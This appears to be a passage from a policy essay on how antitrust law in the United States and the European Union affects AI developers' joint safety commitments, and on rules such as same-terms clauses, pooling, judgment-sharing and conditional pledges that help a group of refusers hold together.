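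The suit could also divide the companies for reasons that have little to do with its merits. In American antitrust cases each defendant is liable for all the damages, and those who lose cannot make the others contribute. Suppose a court found that the subscribers had lost $100 million, which would be tripled to $300 million. If one company had settled for $20 million, the other three would still owe $280 million. If two more had also settled for $20 million each, the last would owe $240 million. Plaintiffs can therefore offer the first defendant a low settlement and use it to pressure the rest.

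### Do the developers need a waiver?

Amodei anticipated the problem in the September essay, where he suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and Lehane said that the company saw no need for one. Amodei and OpenAI may have had different conversations in mind. Developers can probably share information about a dangerous flaw under existing law, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Agreeing on when to train the next model carries much more legal risk.

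Officials have mostly sided with OpenAI on the narrower question. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet with any leading developer that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. But that statement covered information such as malware signatures, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

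The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from new competitors. Some smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Their suspicion is easier to understand because some companies asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

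Congress has not agreed to either. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defence bill. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. As described, it would protect developers who warn each other about a dangerous model, but not an agreement to stop building one. Senator Josh Hawley opposes any exemption. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying on 30 September, "No to them colluding any further." He proposed making companies liable for reckless AI agents instead.

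Antitrust specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were almost as unenthusiastic about an exemption. Most preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition, given the engineers' case. Guidance would help a company deal with the agencies, but consumers or a state could still sue. Felstead suggests amending a law on joint research. That law already ensures that courts weigh qualifying projects case by case and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given danger level would avoid the problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

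### Does the White House Accord give permission?

The Center for AI Safety has some basis for suggesting that the Accord's clause on regular meetings might let companies discuss safety lawfully. The president signed the document, so the Justice Department would look foolish if it sued the companies for holding the meetings. The companies could also cite the clause as an innocent explanation for meeting.

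But a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing an accord. Oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but in 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The president's signature also doesn't bind the subscribers in California or state attorneys general. The clause is more useful for protecting talks about audits than agreements on speed, which the Accord doesn't limit anyway.

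The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also provides a formal route for companies to act together. It lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between them and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It requires official findings, published terms and government supervision of meetings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump posted the Accord on social media after a White House meeting. The Accord does not appear to have come from the Act's procedure.

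Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these steps requires a developer to slow its training, so they carry much less antitrust risk than a joint pause would.

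### The European rules

European Union law is similar but has a written exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if the companies show that it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers could use this exception to defend a common safety test more easily than a common limit on how fast they develop AI. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are also fairly permissive toward joint sustainability standards that are open to everyone and leave each company free to exceed them.

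Rivals can break antitrust law by jointly restraining technical progress, even if they fix no prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel cars' exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided its entire fine, about €727 million, because it had revealed the cartel. American prosecutors have a similar leniency policy for criminal cartels. Where a joint refusal is illegal, the authorities can make the side agreement themselves, by offering immunity to the first member that reports the others.

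## Which rules help a group survive a member's deal?

Members that may lawfully refuse together can agree in advance what to do if the opposed party approaches one of them. They might insist on equal terms, share any money from a deal, forbid separate deals or release one another once too many have left. Lenders, airlines and wartime allies have used such rules, with mixed results.

### Two rules in the three-member example

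In the earlier three-member example of divide and conquer, A, B and C each lose 10 if two of them sign. The opposed party makes them public offers in that order and pays each member when they sign. Without a rule, the refusal is safe only while the opposed party stands to gain less than 10. If enforced, a same-terms clause or a pooling rule raises this limit.

Under a same-terms clause, every signer gets the highest price that any signer gets, even if that price is agreed later. Suppose the opposed party would gain 15 from breaking the group. If A has signed for almost nothing and B has refused, C's choice decides the outcome, and C wants 10. The opposed party would then owe A 10 too, and the total of 20 is more than it would gain, so it gives up. B can foresee this and knows that refusing would work, so B also wants 10, with the same result. If A refuses, the opposed party needs both B and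 C, which again costs 20. Paying A more at the start doesn't help either. A's refusal would save the group, so A won't help to break it for less than 10, and the next signer would then be entitled to 10 as well. The clause therefore protects the group as long as the opposed party's gain is below 20.

The clause is almost useless when the opposed party's gain is above 20. With a gain of 25, that party can afford to pay B and C to sign if A refuses, or A and C if B refuses. Neither A nor B can preserve the joint refusal alone, so both sign for almost nothing, and the clause entitles C only to the same amount.

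Spier and Che found this weakness in lawsuits. A ban on unequal offers fully protects the plaintiffs in their model if the defendant approaches them all at once, but not if it approaches them one at a time. In the earlier example, two plaintiffs would gain 4 each by suing together, but neither could afford to sue alone. The defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If the first accepts, the second has no case worth pursuing and also settles for nothing, and the equal offers comply with the ban. If the first refuses, the defendant offers the second 4, the second accepts, and the first still gets nothing.

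In both examples, a member that turns down an offer cannot claim a better one made later. If A could refuse and still claim whatever B and C got, buying B and C would cost 30 instead of 20, and the limit would rise to 30.

A pooling rule also gives a limit of 30, but for a different reason. Under this rule, the members split every payment equally, whether or not they signed. A member whose signature breaks the refusal loses 10 but keeps only a third of the payment, so it asks for 30. If the opposed party would gain less than 30, it won't pay C. B therefore knows that the refusal will hold if B doesn't sign, and asks for 30 too. A's signature alone doesn't break the refusal, so the limit is 30, the group's whole loss. Above that limit, the opposed party can still break the refusal, but it has to pay the full 30, and no member ends up worse off.

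The table adds the case in which one signature is enough.

| Rule | Limit if two signatures are needed | Limit if one is enough | What members get above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | At most 10, all to one member |
| Same terms | 20 | 10 | Almost nothing |
| Equal sharing | 30 | 30 | 10 each |

If one signature is enough, the same-terms clause adds no protection, because there is no second signer to pay. Hidden payments defeat both rules. If the opposed party can hide a payment of 10 to C in an unrelated contract, C keeps all of it and nobody else can claim a matching sum, so both limits fall back to 10.

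### Same terms for lenders and trading partners

Lenders to a country that can't repay its debts have a similar problem. A lender that forgives part of what it is owed frees money that the country can use to pay the others, so each would rather wait. The Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, addresses this with a rule called comparability of treatment. A country that gets relief from the Club promises not to give other lenders a better deal. The World Bank's *Achieving Comparability of Treatment under the G20's Common Framework* notes that the Club formally adopted the principle in 2004 but had always applied it. A template agreement from the G20 (2026) contains a similar promise.

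The rule binds only the debtor, because lenders outside the Club haven't agreed to it. Some agreements let the Club cancel the relief and demand the whole debt at once if the debtor breaks the rule, but this threat is hard to believe when the debtor already couldn't pay. Refusing to approve a deal can work better. In November 2023 the governments that had lent to Zambia rejected its provisional deal with private bondholders because they thought it gave the bondholders too much, and Zambia announced revised terms in March 2024.

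Members can also disagree about whether two deals are comparable. The Club looks at the fall in the debt's present value, the extra time the debtor gets, and the reduction in payments during the country's programme with the International Monetary Fund. If a country owes two lenders 100 each next year, one might agree to wait nine more years for the full 100 while the other accepts 64 next year. At the 5 percent discount rate the Club uses for low-income countries, each has given up about 36 percent of the value. At 10 percent, the lender that waits has given up about 58 percent and the other still 36. Lazard (2022), a bank that advises debtor countries, argued for replacing the Club's discretion with simple and precise guidelines. The Club's reason for flexibility is that some lenders would rather lose part of the debt than wait, while others would rather wait.

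In trade, the most-favoured-nation rule requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to offer one another the same tariffs. Without the rule, Australia might make a concession to get a lower Japanese tariff on beef, only for Japan to give the United States an even lower one. Bagwell and Staiger call this bilateral opportunism. The rule would give Australia the lower tariff too, but the deal between Japan and the United States could still move world prices against Australia. Bagwell and Staiger argue that equal treatment protects outsiders when the two countries making a deal also open their markets by equal amounts, because world prices then stay the same.

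The order of the talks also matters. *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) found that equal treatment alone leaves two problems when governments negotiate in pairs, one pair after another. A later pair can take value from an earlier partner, and an early pair can design its deal to gain at the expense of later ones. Bagwell and Staiger look to the WTO's other rules, including those on renegotiation and on compensation for lost benefits, to correct these problems.

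### When a right to the same deal is worthless

A member can't claim equal terms if it doesn't know what the others got. The economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 how secret offers can hurt even the party that makes them. Suppose two shops sell a product whose price per tonne is 12 minus the number of tonnes on sale, and the supplier has no costs. The supplier earns most if each shop sells 3 tonnes. The price is 6, and the supplier can charge each shop its whole revenue of 18. But once the first shop has paid, the supplier can secretly sell the second shop 4.5 tonnes. The price falls to 4.5, so the second shop takes in 20.25 and the first 13.5. The first shop can foresee this, so it won't pay 18.

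Suppose the first shop discovers the second contract and has the right to switch to it. If it switched, it would also buy 4.5 tonnes for 20.25, the price would fall to 3, and it would lose 6.75. It loses only 4.5 under its original contract, so it doesn't switch. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, concluded that such clauses generally can't stop a supplier from exploiting one firm through a deal with another. Economists still dispute how general this result is. Liang, in *Comment to McAfee and Schwarz (AER,1994)*, summarises an objection by Marx and Shaffer that the proof covers only outcomes in which nobody uses the clause.

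A developer that claims the same terms as a rival's military contract could be in the same position as the first shop. The contract may have been valuable to the rival because the rival was the main supplier. The buyer may have little left to buy by the time the second developer makes its claim.

The opposed party may even want a same-terms clause. Spier studies a defendant facing many plaintiffs, some of whom turn down early offers because they expect better ones later. If the defendant promises early settlers any better terms that later ones get, raising its offer becomes more expensive, so plaintiffs have less reason to wait. Members that want such a clause to strengthen a refusal should therefore check that it wouldn't instead help the opposed party keep its offers low.

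### Sharing the bill

American antitrust defendants use a form of pooling to protect those who stay in a case when others settle. In the earlier example of four AI developers facing $300 million in damages, one company's $20 million settlement left the other three owing $280 million. Antitrust law lets defendants divide a judgment only by their own agreement, according to a court opinion reproduced in Applied Antitrust's *The Private Right of Action* (2021).

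In a judgment-sharing agreement, the defendants fix their shares in advance and promise that any settlement will reduce the plaintiff's claim by the settler's whole share. If the four developers had equal shares, the $20 million settlement would take $75 million off the claim. The other three would then owe $225 million, or $75 million each, the same as if nobody had settled. The plaintiff would lose $55 million on the settlement, so it has much less reason to offer one like it.

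Chicken producers accused of fixing prices had an agreement like this. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2022), the plaintiffs objected that the agreement defeated the purpose of joint liability, amounted to a boycott of settlements that lacked the required clause, and made each defendant give the others a copy of any settlement. The judge upheld the agreement, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Orrick's *Antitrust Judgment-Sharing Agreements Remain Viable (For Now) After Supreme Court Denies Certiorari* (2024) cautions that the unusual procedure in that case limits its importance for other cases.

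These agreements let a defendant settle but keep the settlement from harming the rest. They are also easier to enforce than most promises among members of a joint refusal, because the defendants have a signed contract and can sue a settler who leaves out the clause. They don't protect against a defendant who never joined.

The airlines' Mutual Aid Pact paid members for holding out against a strike. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Air Line Pilots Association International v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1974), six airlines created it in 1958. If a strike grounded one of them, the others paid it the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, minus the cost of carrying them. This removed the usual pressure of a whipsaw strike, in which a union strikes one company while its competitors keep operating and take its customers.

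The members soon added a guaranteed minimum. From 1969, a grounded airline could receive 50 percent of its normal operating expenses for the first two weeks, falling in stages to 35 percent after four weeks. For example, an airline that normally spent $1 million a day and received $300,000 a day of its rivals' extra revenue would get another $200,000 a day from the members for the first two weeks. No member had to pay more than 1 percent of its previous year's revenue towards this top-up.

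The insurance could be too generous. Time reported that strikes had shut down Northwest, the Pact's biggest beneficiary, about one day in ten since 1960, and that the payments let it show a profit during one of them. The airlines' regulator thought airlines still had good reasons to settle, since a struck airline lost its normal profits during the strike and passengers afterwards. But Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, concluded from the Pact's full twenty years that it seemed to have brought higher costs and benefits and longer strikes, "but little else".

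Longer strikes didn't win the airlines much either. *Does strike insurance matter?* (Crémieux, 1996) found that the Pact had no significant effect on the earnings of flight attendants or mechanics and lowered pilots' earnings by about 3 percent, a barely significant result. Each airline negotiated with its own unions, so these results don't show whether the Pact would have kept a joint refusal together.

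The pilots' union ended the Pact through Congress. ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report* reports that earlier bills to repeal it had failed, so in 1978 the union sponsored restrictions that removed most of its value. The current version of those limits, *49 U.S.C. § 42111* (1994), bars payments for losses in the first 30 days of a strike and requires binding arbitration if the strikers ask for it. The Pact had always needed government approval, so it could be defeated politically even if its members stayed loyal.

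### Promises not to make peace separately

The strictest rule forbids separate deals. In the *Declaration between the United Kingdom, France, and Russia* (1915), signed in London on 5 September 1914, the three governments promised not to make a separate peace with Germany and its allies. Under the text printed in the Timaru Herald's *To the Bitter End* (1914), none of them could demand peace terms without the others' agreement, so each had a veto. In the three-member example, an enforced veto raises the limit to 30 because every member can insist on 10.

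Russia broke the promise after the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917. They rejected the old government's commitments and signed a separate peace at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. The allies had no penalty ready that could change this decision, and the Bolsheviks wanted peace more than allied goodwill. Romania had relied on Russian troops and couldn't continue without them, so it made its own peace two months later. Britain, France and Italy could continue without Russia, and they fought on, now with American help.

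Britain and France made a similar promise in March 1940, but the French army collapsed and France signed an armistice with Germany three months later. A ban on separate deals can deter a member that is merely tempted to make one, but not a member that can no longer carry on.

The Declaration by United Nations, which 26 governments signed at the start of 1942, did better. Each promised not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies, and none of the leading signatories did. The promise covered only enemies a government was already at war with, so the Soviet Union could sign while staying at peace with Japan. It's hard to know how much the declaration contributed. By 1943 the main allies were demanding unconditional surrender and increasingly expected to win, which gave them less reason to settle early. Unlike the American colonies in their Continental Association, the signatories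 had not agreed in advance how to punish a member that left.

### Allowing harmless exceptions

Members may not want to ban every separate deal, since some do the others no harm. Article 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is a possible model. It lets some members of a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty provides for this. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor prohibits it, they may still make it as long as it doesn't affect the other members' rights, make their duties harder to perform, or undermine the purpose of the whole treaty. They normally have to tell the others what they intend to do before they conclude the agreement.

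*Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only*, a commentary on the rule, explains that amending a treaty with many members can be almost impossible, and that some members may want stricter standards than the rest will accept. Article 41 lets those members adopt the stricter standards among themselves. It doesn't cover a member's deal with an outsider, such as a customer, but a joint refusal could borrow its tests and notice requirement.

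Article 41 doesn't specify who decides whether a change is harmless. Peru relied on it in a WTO dispute over import duties, arguing that Guatemala had accepted the duties in a trade agreement that was not yet in force. In 2015 the WTO's appeal judges rejected the argument and held that the organisation's own rules on exceptions took priority. AI developers that disagreed over a Pentagon contract had no such court to settle the question and could appeal only to public opinion.

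### Pledges that depend on the others

In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute to a project only if total contributions reach a target. Crowdfunding sites use this rule when they charge backers only if a project meets its goal. Contributors risk little by going first, so the contract is well suited to a stag hunt.

Treaties use minimum-participation clauses for the same purpose. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, several months after the European Union backed its bid to join the WTO. The clause protected countries from bearing the treaty's costs with too few partners, but it also gave Russia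 bargaining power.

A stricter condition can keep an agreement from ever taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries. Several have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so it is still not in force.

The Kyoto Protocol's condition applied only to its entry into force, so the other members were still bound when Canada withdrew in 2012. The conditional pledges in AI developers' safety frameworks can lapse at any time, depending on what a rival does.

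The three-member example shows why the condition should match the exit threshold. If the pledges lapse when anyone signs, the opposed party has to get only one member to break its word. Once it has A's signature and a gain above 10, it can get B's for almost nothing. If the pledges lapse only after two members have signed, B and C are still bound after A leaves, and the refusal survives.

### What AI developers could adopt

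The simplest improvement is disclosure: a developer could promise to publish every contract clause about the uses its pledge covers. A customer may object, especially when the work is classified, but Congress could make publication a condition of funding such contracts. Securities regulators already make listed companies file their most important contracts, but a $200 million deal may be too small for a large developer to have to file, and companies can often black out sensitive terms. Disclosure makes a conditional pledge safer, because members no longer have to react to rumours. It can't reduce the damage when a member really does leave, and it may lead others to leave sooner, because they all learn at once that they are free to.

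Prior notice would give the other developers a chance to respond before a deal is final. Each developer could promise, say, 30 days' public notice of talks about a restricted use. Separate promises carry less antitrust risk than a pact, but only a company's board, staff and customers could enforce them. Notice could backfire if rivals' pledges lapse as soon as talks begin. A buyer that needs only one supplier could then open talks with one developer just to release the others from their pledges, and they might hurry to sign first. The pledges should therefore stay in force until the other developers have had time to read the finished contract.

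They would also need an agreed test for that contract. For a pledge against mass surveillance, the test might be whether the customer could use the model to analyse lawfully bought records on large numbers of Americans. OpenAI's first published text would probably have failed. The revised text might have passed, depending on how the test treated the word "deliberate". The developers could ask a panel of outside lawyers to apply it, though the panel could only publish its opinion and might need security clearances to see the full contract. Without such a test, conditional pledges are dangerous, because a developer that wants to leave can claim that a rival already has. A test that counted every small compromise as an exit would also be dangerous.

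Outside verification matters most for pledges to slow down. Evaluators working inside a company can report a breach, but they can't stop it unless the company or a government acts on what they find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips that could prove to other countries how their owners were using them. In their model of two rival powers, one side's detected breach ends the agreement for both, as under a strict conditional pledge. Staying in the agreement is worth 1. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

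*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1,

where *U* is the value of winning a race, *d* is the chance that racing ends in disaster for both, and *w* is the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 10 percent, cheating pays only for a side with more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the cheat's chances close to even. They acknowledge that the model treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, which may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

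Even with good verification, the agreement could end suddenly, because both sides would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately switch them to forbidden training. Chips that enforced the limits themselves would prevent most breaches, but a side that got around them could gain a large lead while its rival was still bound. With verification alone, a conditional pledge protects members from a long hidden breach, but the discovery of a breach can start a race. The members could reduce this danger by agreeing on smaller responses to smaller breaches, such as extra inspections.

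A statute would remove the condition. Regulators and courts could enforce the statute by imposing fines or stopping a training run. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes.

The government could still grant exemptions from such a law, and it may also be the customer. If Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI to analyse bought data on Americans, no developer could permit it by contract, but the executive branch would largely be policing itself. Limits on training face a harder problem, because an American law wouldn't bind developers in China. Congress might therefore let the limits lapse if foreign developers raced ahead. A single foreign breach could then free every American developer at once, unless a regulator had to confirm the breach first and relax the limits in stages.
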